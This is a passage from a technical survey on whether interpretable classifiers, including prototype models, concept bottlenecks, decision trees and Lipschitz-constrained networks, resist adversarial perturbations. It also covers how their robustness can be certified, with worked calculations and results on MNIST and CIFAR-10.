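All three models classify by comparing the input with prototypes that a person can inspect. The models are about equally readable, so readable prototypes alone cannot explain why they differ in robustness. Attacks on GLVQ and GTLVQ often produced images partway between two digits, as attacks on ABS did.

Schott and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier in effect keeps every training image as a prototype, so its results indicate how robust plain distances can be. Its accuracy under attack is 53% in L2, far above the 8% of an ordinary network, but a poor 22% in L∞. The choice of attack mattered here too, since the Boundary Attack alone left it with 73% in L2. The same distance argument can also certify the robustness of prototype classifiers, which is stronger evidence than surviving an attack.

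An attacker might also tamper with a deep prototype network itself instead of the image. *Birds look like cars* (2025) studies this threat in image models that are interpretable by design. It argues that concept bottleneck models are harder to manipulate this way than prototype networks, because their training ties each concept to human-provided labels. This argument has little bearing on altered images, which are the more common threat to concept models.

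### A readable last stage on a black-box first stage

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network predicts named concepts from the image, such as "red" or "curved beak", and a simple model then predicts the class from those concepts alone. If the answer is wrong, a person can see which concept led to it. But the network that predicts the concepts is usually as opaque as any other neural network.

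Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, analyse a version in which the last stage is a probabilistic circuit, a model that can calculate the probability of each class given any combination of attributes. The probability of class y for an image x is

P(y | x) = sum over all combinations a of P(a | x) · P(y | a).

The recognition network supplies P(a | x), and the circuit supplies P(y | a). Take a no-entry sign that is red and round with a slash, and suppose the network is certain of the shape and the slash. It gives red a probability of 0.95 and blue 0.05. The circuit gives "no entry" a probability of 0.99 if the sign is red and 0.02 if it is blue. The model's probability for "no entry" is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.94. If an attacker changes a few pixels so that the network gives red only 0.10, that probability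 falls to 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.12, and the model no longer classifies the image as a no-entry sign.

The circuit worked correctly in this example. It doesn't receive the image as input, so it can't distinguish a red sign that the network misidentified as blue from one that really is blue. A readable circuit helps a person notice the mistake afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

Chen and Zhao prove that the class probabilities can't change by more than the attribute probabilities do. In the example, the attribute probabilities shift by 0.85 and the class probability by 0.82. They conclude that the robustness of the whole model depends only on the recognition network, and that the circuit is "free for robustness", meaning that it doesn't amplify an attack. But if the attacker can change the attributes completely, the theorem allows the class to change completely too.

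A classifier's last stage can correct some mistakes in the attributes if they are redundant. Chen and Zhao's improved model, RNPC, treats a combination with a few wrong attributes as the nearest common combination, similar to how an error-correcting code works. In one of their datasets, each image contains five MNIST digits, and the task is to give their sum. Chen and Zhao allowed only combinations in which any two classes differ in all five digits, so the model can still identify the right class after misreading two.

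Under a PGD attack on the recognition of one digit at a time, with an L∞ budget of 0.11, the original circuit model's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. An ordinary concept bottleneck and a model that reasons with logical rules did worse than both. All four had about 99% clean accuracy. When the attack targeted two digits, RNPC was still 37 points ahead of the best alternative, but its lead tended to shrink when the attack targeted more digits than it can correct.

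This robustness depends heavily on how Chen and Zhao built the dataset. Real classes often differ in a single attribute, and if an attack changes that attribute, the others can't correct the error. The attacks also targeted the attributes rather than the final class, whereas an adaptive attacker would choose whichever set of attributes changes RNPC's answer most easily. The experiments compare concept models only with each other, so they don't show whether concept models are more robust than ordinary black-box networks.

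On traffic signs, RNPC had little or no advantage over the original circuit model. An attack on one attribute also disturbed the others, apparently because the network had learned correlations between them. For example, all diamond-shaped signs in the data were white, so the network may rely partly on shape to predict colour. Chen and Zhao reduced the problem by training the recognition network on adversarial examples, so the improved result does not count as robustness without adversarial training.

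### Attacks on the concepts themselves

Some researchers argue that a concept layer makes a model easier to attack. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, tests a model that predicts 312 attributes of a bird and then uses a linear layer to choose among 15 species. With a linear layer, the smallest change in concept values that makes species t overtake species y has the length

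(score of y − score of t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖,

where w_t and w_y are the weights for the two species. If y leads by 2 and the weights differ by a vector of length 4, a change of 0.5 is enough. Sridhar reports a typical length of 0.46 for the standard model and concludes that it is highly vulnerable.

This calculation is adapted to the design, but it assumes that the attacker can set the concept values directly, whereas a real attacker has to find pixels that produce them. Sridhar points out that the pixel change must be at least the concept change divided by L, the Lipschitz constant of the network that predicts the concepts. This is correct, but it doesn't give a pixel budget without a value for L. Sridhar also claims that larger concept changes always need larger pixel changes, which doesn't follow. If "curved beak" responds ten times as strongly to pixel changes as "long tail", changing the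 beak value by 0.2 takes a smaller pixel change than changing the tail value by 0.1.

Sridhar also proposes a defence, SPECTRA, which rewards larger values of these lengths during training. According to the abstract, SPECTRA raises the length from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but these two results come from different settings. The model with a length of about 4,250 has 61.6% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for the standard model. The model with 70.2% accuracy has a length of 14.3.

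Neither length, 4,250 or 14.3, is plausible as a distance between sets of concept values. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. Replacing one bird's values with those of a bird that gets a different answer changes the first bird's answer, so no bird can be 4,250 away from a different answer. For any two such birds, the distances to a change of answer also add up to at most 17.7, so the average can't be 14.3 unless the model gives most birds the same answer. Dividing by very small weight differences may have inflated the results. The only evidence from attacks on pixels is two example images, so it is unclear whether SPECTRA makes the model more robust.

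*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) gives a more balanced comparison of a concept bottleneck with a standard classifier. It uses generated bird images and runs Auto-PGD through the generator and classifier together, so the attack changes the generator's inputs instead of individual pixels. The concept bottleneck was more robust than the standard model when the attack changed the generator's latent code (its internal description of the picture), but less robust when it changed the concepts. Under random changes to either input, the concept bottleneck had no advantage.

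This pattern makes sense because a bottleneck passes on only what affects the concepts. It can filter out some irrelevant changes, but an attacker who can change the concepts can directly affect the prediction. The paper presents the experiment as a stress test of the whole pipeline, not a head-to-head comparison, and its attacks don't match any of the usual pixel budgets.

### Music emotion recognition

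Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, ran one of the few comparisons between an interpretable model and a closely matched black box. Their models predict eight emotion ratings for film music, such as how tense or tender it sounds. The interpretable model first predicts seven musical properties, including melodiousness and dissonance, and a linear layer then predicts the ratings from these. One black box has the same layers, including the seven-unit bottleneck, but its seven units are not trained to predict the musical properties. The other has no bottleneck. Hoedt and colleagues also trained both black boxes on adversarial examples and repeated the training of every model ten times.

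The attack used iterative gradient steps like PGD but without a random start. It changed each value of the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, by at most 0.001, and ran for up to 1,000 steps. On clean music, all the models had an average error of 0.10 or 0.11 on a scale of 0 to 1, though the interpretable model's predictions correlated somewhat less with the true ratings (0.67) than the matched black box's did (0.70). Under attack, the error of both black boxes grew much more than that of the interpretable model, which did about as well as the adversarially trained versions.

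The interpretable model also had more training data. It learned the musical properties from about 5,000 clips, while the black boxes learned only from the film music, which has 360 clips in all. More data and seven extra ratings per clip could make a network more robust even if it were not interpretable. The adversarially trained models were not a demanding standard either, because they were trained on adversarial examples only in every fifth pass through the data.

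The attack was somewhat crude. Its step size was 0.002, twice the budget, so each step either left a value at one limit or moved it to the other. Hoedt and colleagues chose this setting because it worked well on separate validation clips, but smaller steps and random starts might do more damage. They did not design an attack for the bottleneck, though this matters less here because gradients pass easily through a linear layer.

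The difference between the models was statistically significant, but the test seems to treat 36 test clips in ten training runs as 360 independent measurements, which overstates the certainty. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one interpretable model on one task.

### Neurons approved by a person

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, tried to make every layer of a small convolutional network readable. They trained the network one layer at a time and showed a user which parts of sample images each neuron responded to. If the user recognised a meaningful pattern, such as a horizontal line or a corner, Pan and Zhang froze that neuron. They retrained the others and asked again until the user had approved every neuron or approved no new ones.

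To encourage clear patterns, the training also used a sparsity penalty, which discourages neurons from responding too much. Pan and Zhang sensibly included a control network with this penalty but no human approval. The table shows accuracy on MNIST under PGD, presumably with budgets in the L∞ norm.

| Training | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 71.2% | 26.5% | 3.7% |
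| Sparsity penalty only | 98.4% | 77.7% | 35.5% | 5.1% |
| Human-approved neurons | 98.4% | 79.1% | 39.2% | 6.1% |

At a budget of 0.2, sparsity accounts for 9.0 of the 12.7 points gained. The remaining 3.7 points may not come from human approval, because the approved network, unlike the control, also had a penalty for duplicate neurons. At the usual budget of 0.3, all three networks fail on almost every image, whereas rounding the pixels alone gave Schott and colleagues' ordinary network 64% accuracy.

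Approval seemed to matter more on a dataset of coloured digits, where accuracy at a budget of 0.1 was 8.8% for the ordinary network, 19.0% with sparsity and 32.1% with approved neurons. At a budget of 0.2, all three were below 4%. PGD is a suitable attack for these networks because they have ordinary layers and exact gradients, so the lack of an adaptive attack is a minor weakness. Pan and Zhang's failure to report how much the results vary between training runs or between users is a more important one.

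### Where the results agree and conflict

Interpretable models did better than ordinary networks in several of these comparisons, but they usually also differed in some other way that could explain the advantage. ABS and GLVQ classify by distance, the music model had more data, and Pan and Zhang's network had extra penalties. In comparisons that separated readability from these other differences, readability contributed little to robustness. The three LVQ models are similarly readable but differ in robustness, and on MNIST, human approval added at most a few points beyond sparsity alone.

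The studies disagree most about concept bottlenecks. Hoedt and colleagues found theirs much more robust than a black box, Sridhar considers such models highly vulnerable, and *Interpretable but Fragile?* finds both advantages and disadvantages. Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the attacker may change. Hoedt and colleagues limited changes to the input, while Sridhar assumed in the calculation that the attacker can rewrite the concepts without penalty. A model can resist small input changes and still give a different answer when one concept changes, as it should if that concept distinguishes two classes.

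Chen and Zhao suggest that the simple last stages of other concept models may make them less robust, which seems to contradict the music result. But they compared concept models only with one another, so a concept bottleneck could be less robust than their circuit model and still more robust than a black box.

A small change to the music experiment would help separate the effect of readability from that of extra labels. Researchers could replace the seven musical properties with seven random mixtures of them, such as 0.6 times melodiousness minus 0.8 times dissonance. A bottleneck trained on these mixtures would use the same clips and essentially the same information, but a person couldn't say what its units mean. If this bottleneck withstood attacks as well as the readable one, training on extra labels would explain the robustness. If it did clearly worse, that would be much better evidence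 that readable features help.

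## Robustness proofs for prototypes, trees and linear models

For some simple models, a short calculation can prove that no permitted change to the input will alter the prediction. Testing a model against attacks can't prove this, because a stronger attack might still succeed.

### What a certificate is

A certificate for an input x is a radius r with a proof that no change smaller than r alters the classifier's answer. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, a valid certificate is never larger than d(x), and it is exact when r = d(x). Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate larger than ε. For example, if five correctly classified images have certificates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.5, certified accuracy at 0.3 is 60%. The other two images may also be robust at 0.3, since a loose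 proof can give a radius far below d(x).

When certified accuracy equals the accuracy measured under attack, the true robust accuracy is known.

Computing d(x) exactly means searching all possible changes for the smallest successful one. For neural networks this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in manageable time as the network grows. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, note that the usual exact method takes time exponential in the number of hidden neurons. Simple models avoid the problem because their class boundaries are flat, or because the search splits into small independent parts.

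### Linear models

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score w · x + b and chooses the class by its sign. A change δ moves the score by w · δ. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker gains most by moving every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the L1 norm of w. Under an L2 budget, the best direction is w itself, and the score moves by ε times the L2 norm of w. In general, the largest movement is ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm: L1 for an L∞ attack and L2 for an L2 attack. The answer changes when this movement reaches the size of the score, so the distance to the boundary is

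d(x) = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖*.

A linear classifier with a weight of 0.01 on each of MNIST's 784 pixels is very easy to interpret, because it just adds up the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Changing one pixel by 0.3 moves the score by 0.003. But the L1 norm of the weights is 7.84, so an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.3 can move the score by up to 0.3 × 7.84 ≈ 2.35. An image with a score of 1 is therefore at an L∞ distance of 1/7.84, or about 0.13, from the decision boundary.

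The same image is quite safe from L2 attacks. The L2 norm of the weights is 0.01 × 28 = 0.28, so the boundary is 1/0.28, or about 3.6, away. That is more than twice the L2 budget of 1.5 used in several attack tests on MNIST.

The formula also explains why Tsipras and colleagues' linear classifier was robust when restricted to pixels strongly correlated with the label. Each weakly informative pixel adds its weight to the L1 norm but contributes little to the score of a typical image. Dropping such pixels therefore shrinks the denominator more than the numerator. Anyone can use a linear model's readable weights to calculate how fragile it is, though being readable doesn't make the model robust.

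### Two bounds for nearest-prototype classifiers

Let d⁺ and d⁻ again be the distances from the input to the nearest prototypes of the right class and of any other class, but this time not squared. As with ABS, the triangle inequality means that a change of size ε can increase d⁺ by at most ε and reduce d⁻ by at most ε, which gives the certificate

r = (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2.

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved this bound for a wide class of distances. Computing it takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already calculated both distances. But the certificate holds only for changes measured with the classifier's own distance. GMLVQ's certificate, for example, applies to its learned distance and not to pixel changes, so the model can have a certificate and still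 be susceptible to attack.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, obtain a larger radius for classifiers that use the L2 distance. Let u be a prototype of the right class and v one of a wrong class. The classifier prefers u as long as

‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖² > 0.

Multiplying out the squares gives a term ‖x‖² in each, and the two cancel. What remains is 2(u − v) · x plus a constant, which is a linear score. The boundary between two prototypes is therefore a flat surface, or hyperplane, and the formula for linear models gives the distance to it:

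r = (‖x − v‖² − ‖x − u‖²) / (2‖u − v‖*).

Suppose the input is at 0 on a line, the right prototype at 1 and the wrong one at 4. The triangle inequality gives a bound of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The hyperplane bound is (16 − 1)/(2 × 3) = 2.5, which is exact because the boundary lies halfway between 1 and 4. The first bound is too low because it allows for the input moving away from the right prototype while approaching the wrong one. Here, the input has to pass the right prototype first. If the right prototype were at −1 instead, both bounds would be 1.5.

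Images usually resemble the first case more than the second. An image might be a distance of 6 from the right prototype and 7 from the wrong one, with the prototypes 4 apart. The triangle inequality certifies a radius of 0.5, and the hyperplane bound certifies about 1.6.

With many prototypes, an attacker who wants the image to match a particular wrong prototype must move it closer to that prototype than to every right one. This means crossing one hyperplane for each right prototype, so the distance to the farthest of these hyperplanes is a lower bound on how far the image must move. The certificate is the smallest such bound over all the wrong prototypes. It can be smaller than d(x), because an image moved to the nearest point on the farthest hyperplane may not have crossed the others. Finding the exact value requires a search that considers all the hyperplanes together.

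### The range of pixel values

Hyperplane calculations can also underestimate robustness because they allow pixel values below 0 or above 1. In the linear example with 784 equal weights, an attacker lowers the score by darkening pixels. If 600 pixels are already black, only 184 can get darker, so the score can fall by at most 0.3 × 184 × 0.01 = 0.55 instead of 2.35. Voráček and Hein's certificates take these limits on pixel values into account. The table shows average certified L2 radii on the MNIST test set for their 4,000-prototype classifier.

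| Calculation | Average L2 radius |
|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | 0.39 |
| Hyperplanes | 1.86 |
| Hyperplanes with pixels between 0 and 1 | 1.96 |
| Exact | 1.99 |

The triangle inequality certifies about a fifth of the true radius, so almost all of the gain comes from replacing it with the hyperplane bound. The restricted hyperplane bound takes 33 seconds for all 10,000 test images, while the exact calculation takes about half a second per image.

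### Which combinations of norms are tractable

The norm the classifier uses to compare images can differ from the one that limits the attacker. Voráček and Hein work out how hard it is to compute the exact d(x) for each combination of norms when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. "Efficient" here means the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

| Distance used by the classifier | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
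|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | efficient |
| L2 | efficient | efficient | efficient |
| L∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

For L1 classifiers, even comparing two prototypes is NP-hard under L1 and L2 attacks. The proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing items to pack for the most value within a weight limit. Each pixel is an item whose weight is the share of the budget needed to change it. For L∞ classifiers, comparing two prototypes is easy. The problem is hard only because many comparisons must be satisfied at once, so good lower bounds can still be computed efficiently.

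L2 is the only distance for the classifier that allows exact results against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. Voráček and Hein certify one L2 classifier against an attacker who can choose an L1 budget of 1, an L2 budget of 0.3 or an L∞ budget of 0.1. The classifier's exact robust accuracy on MNIST is 85.8%. A neural network trained for such guarantees has 79.2% certified accuracy, although its true robust accuracy could be as high as 87.6%.

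### Results on MNIST

The table gives Voráček and Hein's figures at an L2 budget of 1.58, which is common in work on certificates. PNPC is their prototype classifier, and GLVQ is Saralajew and colleagues' version of the older method. GloRob, OrthConv and CAP are neural networks with certificates. The last column gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. For the networks, this bound comes from attacks.

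| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| GloRob | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
| OrthConv | 98.1% | 61.0% | 75.5% |
| CAP | 88.1% | 44.5% | 67.9% |

PNPC, the prototype model, has the highest certified accuracy in the table. Its clearest advantage is that its true robust accuracy is known exactly, at 73.0%. GloRob's is only known to lie between 62.8% and 81.9%, so GloRob may be more robust.

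The robust accuracy that can be certified for a GLVQ model depends heavily on the proof method. At this budget, Saralajew and colleagues certified only 34.4% using the triangle inequality, while Voráček and Hein's exact calculation gave 67.1%.

Exact results also help show whether attacks miss adversarial examples. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the nearest-neighbour classifier has 52.1% exact robust accuracy. Schott and colleagues measured 53% with their combined attacks, so those attacks apparently found nearly all the adversarial examples.

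Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, can do better than PNPC at some budgets. One smoothed network has 81.8% certified accuracy at a budget of 1.5, against 75.5% for PNPC, but it can certify nothing at 2.0, where PNPC has 56.1%. A second version with more noise certifies 44.9% at 2.0 but has only 93.7% clean accuracy. The smoothing certificates are probabilistic because they rely on random samples.

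Prototype models do worse under the L∞ norm. At the usual budget of 0.3, Voráček and Hein certify 78.7% for their own L∞ model and 80.8% for an L∞ version of GLVQ, while the best networks they list reach about 93%.

### Prototypes without a margin

PNPC's training maximises the certified radius up to a cap, so it is a form of certified training. GLVQ is better evidence for robustness by design because its usual objective predates research on adversarial examples in neural networks and doesn't target a perturbation budget. Saralajew and colleagues also tried an objective that targets a chosen budget, but the usual one often gave higher certified accuracy at almost all budgets.

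The training objective matters more for robustness than the use of prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues tested another prototype model, RSLVQ, which converts distances into class probabilities and trains with cross-entropy, as ordinary neural networks do. Its clean accuracy on MNIST was 98.3%, higher than GLVQ's, but a PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to zero.

Certificates can also help a classifier decide when to abstain. If the certificate for an incoming image is larger than ε, every image within ε of it gets the same answer, including the original that an attacker may have started from. If the classifier accepts only such images, no attack within the budget can change an accepted answer, although the model may have been wrong about the original too. On MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3, this rule rejects about 20% of unaltered test images, many of them ambiguous. Most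 of the rejected 9s are close to a prototype of a 4. An attacker could still cause more rejections by moving images towards a decision boundary.

### Decision stumps

A decision stump compares one pixel with a threshold and outputs one of two numbers. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many stumps and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Boosting builds an ensemble one stump at a time, choosing each to reduce the errors that remain.

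Suppose an ensemble has two stumps on different pixels:

- Stump A adds 3 if pixel 1 is at least 0.5, and −1 otherwise.
- Stump B adds 2 if pixel 2 is below 0.5, and −1 otherwise.

An image with pixel values 0.75 and 0.25 gets a score of 3 + 2 = 5. An L∞ budget of 0.3 applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can lower pixel 1 to 0.45 and also raise pixel 2 to 0.55. The worst total is therefore the sum of the two worst outputs, −1 + (−1) = −2, and the class changes.

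This does not work for an L2 budget of 0.3. Each pixel needs a change of about 0.25, so the two changes together have a length of √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. The attacker can make only one of them, which leaves the score positive, at −1 + 2 = 1 in the worst case. An L2 calculation must account for how the budget is divided among pixels, while an L∞ calculation can treat each pixel separately.

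Stumps that test the same pixel have to be evaluated together, because a pixel can't be below 0.3 and above 0.7 at once. Their combined output changes only at their thresholds, so it is enough to check one value the attacker can reach in each interval between thresholds. Adding the lowest result for each pixel gives the exact worst score. Andriushchenko and Hein show that for T stumps this takes time proportional to T log T, most of it spent sorting the thresholds.

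### Trees

A decision tree is a series of such questions whose answers lead to a leaf, which contains the output. The exact worst case for one tree is still easy to find by checking every leaf that a permitted change can reach. An ensemble is harder because its trees can share pixels, and the same pixel may have to be dark for one tree to reach its worst leaf but bright for another. Finding the exact worst case for an ensemble is NP-hard.

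Andriushchenko and Hein therefore add up the worst reachable leaf value from each tree, even if no single image could reach all of those leaves. The true worst score can't be lower than this sum, so a positive sum proves that the image is robust. The bound is close in practice. On their model for distinguishing 2s from 6s, it certifies 95.9% of the test images at an L∞ budget of 0.3, while the exact figure is 96.2%.

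### Training robust trees

Ordinary training chooses thresholds that separate the training examples well, but ignores how close the examples are to those thresholds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the problem with ten points. Ordinary training picks a split that classifies 80% of them correctly, but an attacker can move every point across it, so its worst-case accuracy is zero. Robust training picks a split on another feature that classifies only 70% correctly but keeps that accuracy under attack.

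Checking every combination of examples that the attacker could move across a threshold would take too long. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four: leaving the examples where they are, moving them all to the left, moving them all to the right, and swapping the two sides. This is fast, but it does not always find the worst case.

The robustness figures for these tree ensembles are the average size of the smallest successful L∞ change, not certified accuracy. For an ensemble of 200 trees on all ten MNIST digits, robust training raised the average found by an attack from 0.072 to 0.373, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.0%. However, an attack can overestimate this distance. For an ordinary ensemble distinguishing 2s from 6s, the same attack gave an average of 0.168, while an exact method gave 0.064. Robust training raised the exact average to 0.315.

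Andriushchenko and Hein instead train stumps on the exact worst-case loss and trees on a proven bound on that loss. The table shows exact robust accuracy for telling 2s from 6s at an L∞ budget of 0.3, with trees of depth 4.

| Training | Stumps, clean | Stumps, robust | Trees, clean | Trees, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.3% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 10.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 97.2% | 86.1% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
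| Andriushchenko and Hein (proven bound) | 97.0% | 90.9% | 99.3% | 96.2% |

Adversarially trained trees had 84.9% robust accuracy, lower than trees trained with either kind of worst-case training. Andriushchenko and Hein attribute the advantage of worst-case training to a bound that is close to the true worst case, which an attack may miss.

Much of the improvement comes from the thresholds. In the robust trees, nearly all thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7, while ordinary and adversarially trained trees have many close to 0 or 1. Satkiewicz's learned thresholds lie in the same middle range, so much of the L∞ robustness of these two very different interpretable designs comes from the gap between black and white pixel values in MNIST.

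On all ten digits, Andriushchenko and Hein's trees have 97.3% clean accuracy and 87.5% exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3. Their robust accuracy is close to the figure of about 88% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the strongest attacks, and higher than the 80% that Satkiewicz measured for his ten-digit model. However, the trees had the advantage of being trained for the worst case at exactly this budget.

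*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) presents GROOT, which efficiently computes the worst-case Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes are on each side of a split. The user can set a different perturbation limit for each feature, which suits tables of measurements better than a single ε. GROOT also has a parameter for the share of inputs that an attacker is likely to alter, because training as if every input were attacked may reduce accuracy for ordinary users. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), an earlier method called TREANT lets users describe an attacker with more flexible rules but takes longer to train.

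### When an ensemble stops being readable

A single tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, and a person can check any decision by following at most five tests. Chen and colleagues trained such trees on medical data, with features scaled from 0 to 1. On a breast cancer dataset, robust training raised the average distance to a wrong answer, computed exactly, from 0.173 to 0.463, and accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.8%. On a diabetes dataset, the distance rose from 0.060 to 0.203, but accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. These are probably the clearest examples of readable models with exactly measured robustness, though the test sets contain only about 150 patients each.

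The ensembles range from four trees to 1,000. An ensemble of 200 trees of depth 8 can require 1,600 tests for one decision, and the result is a sum of 200 numbers. A person can follow each step but can't realistically explain the total. People can probably read only a few shallow trees as a set of rules.

Stump ensembles stay readable at larger sizes because their outputs add up. All the stumps on one pixel combine into a single step-shaped curve that shows how much each brightness level contributes to the score. A person can inspect the whole model as one curve per pixel, much like the weights of a linear classifier. The stump ensemble for 2s and 6s, with 90.9% exact robust accuracy, can therefore be fairly compared with Satkiewicz's two-digit classifier, which kept about 92% accuracy under attack on 3s and 5s. However, 2s and 6s may be easier to tell apart than 3s and 5s. His stroke patterns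 also describe shapes, which single-pixel curves can't do.

Andriushchenko and Hein describe their stumps and trees as much easier to interpret than neural networks. For the large tree ensembles, their evidence is mostly histograms of thresholds and plots of which pixels matter. These help check that the thresholds are in sensible places, but they summarise the model and don't explain individual decisions. The most accurate trees on MNIST are up to 30 levels deep, far too deep for a person to read.

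### Changes outside the chosen norm

A certificate gives little information about changes outside its norm and budget, such as moving a digit sideways by one pixel. It can be converted from one norm to another, but this weakens the guarantee. A change with an L2 length of 0.3 can't alter any pixel by more than 0.3, so an L∞ radius of 0.3 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.3. Conversely, an L2 radius of 1.58 on a 784-pixel image guarantees an L∞ radius of 1.58/28, or about 0.056. The hyperplane formula gives larger radii because it uses the dual of the attack's norm directly. For Voráček and Hein's L2 classifier, the average L∞ radius calculated this way is 0.16, while converting its exact average L2 radius would give only 0.07.

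### Photographs

The models whose robustness proofs take the least computation are not very accurate on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees have 41.5% clean accuracy and 25.3% exact robust accuracy at the usual L∞ budget. Voráček and Hein's L2 prototypes have 49.2% clean accuracy and 41.9% certified accuracy at a small L2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. GloRob has 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at the same budget. Two photographs of the same object can differ in almost every pixel, so pixel thresholds and distances between raw images capture little of what a photograph shows.

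Voráček and Hein therefore also tried a perceptual distance, LPIPS, which correlates better with human judgements of similarity. LPIPS passes both images through AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and measures the L2 distance between the outputs of several layers. The prototype argument still holds because the classifier compares those outputs with an ordinary L2 distance. The resulting model has 80.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 40.5% certified accuracy within a perceptual budget. They compare it with an adversarially trained network from earlier work, which had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under a perceptual attack.

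But the distance comes from a neural network, AlexNet, and a tiny change in pixels can greatly change its outputs. The certificate does not cover such a pixel change, even if a person would not notice it. In attack tests with pixel budgets, the model's accuracy fell to 49% at an L∞ budget of 1/255 and to zero at 8/255. The model is also less readable than a pixel-based prototype classifier, because its prototypes are lists of network outputs, and many such lists do not correspond to any possible image.

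Khan and colleagues prove that dividing the certified radius by the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can stretch distances, gives a guarantee in pixels. Their training penalises excessive stretching between training images and random nearby points, which encourages a small L. Checking random points can't prove that the limit on stretching holds everywhere, so they present their robustness results as empirical rather than certified.

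## Robustness proofs for neural networks

For most deep networks, proofs can only give a lower bound on the distance from an image to the nearest class boundary. Three common methods produce such a bound without running attacks during training: limiting how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, tracking the range of values each neuron can take, and averaging the network's predictions over random noise.

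### Limiting the stretch of each layer

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. In L2, the constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a constant of 1.

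A known constant L turns the gap between the two highest scores into a certificate, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks. An input change of length ε moves the list of class scores by at most Lε. The leading class loses ground fastest if its score falls and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. Each can then move by Lε/√2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 · Lε. The answer can't change within a radius of

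r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

Suppose a network has two layers with constants 3 and 4, so L is at most 12, and its top two scores for an image are 6.0 and 2.6. The certified radius is 3.4/(1.41 × 12), or about 0.2. A network with L = 1 and top two scores of 1.3 and 0.6 has a radius of about 0.5, although its lead is a fifth as large. In a CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappears after a change with an L2 length of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

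Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of an ordinary network's layers usually gives a bound too large to be useful. If one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite, the product of their constants is 4, but together the layers leave every distance unchanged. Most designs avoid this problem by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Every such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any stack of them. Keeping each constant below 1 would also be safe, but the layers might then shrink the differences between classes along with the attack. For example, ten layers that each shrink a difference to 80% of its size would together reduce it to about 11%.

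Researchers keep the matrices orthogonal in several ways. One is to add a penalty to the loss that grows as WᵀW departs from the identity matrix, which makes W only approximately orthogonal. Another is to compute W from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. For a 2 by 2 matrix, for example, the network can learn an angle and use the rotation by that angle, which preserves lengths for any angle.

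The optimiser can also keep a network's matrices orthogonal, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) show in *LipNeXt*. Training starts from orthogonal matrices and rotates them slightly at each step. Because it approximates the rotations for speed, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch to remove accumulated errors. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, the network shifts some of its channels horizontally or vertically by one pixel. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The activation function takes the absolute value of some of its inputs.

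A small constant isn't enough by itself. A network that gives every image the same scores has a constant of zero and is useless. Training therefore also has to widen the lead of the true class, for example by minimising

max(√2 · L · ε − lead, 0),

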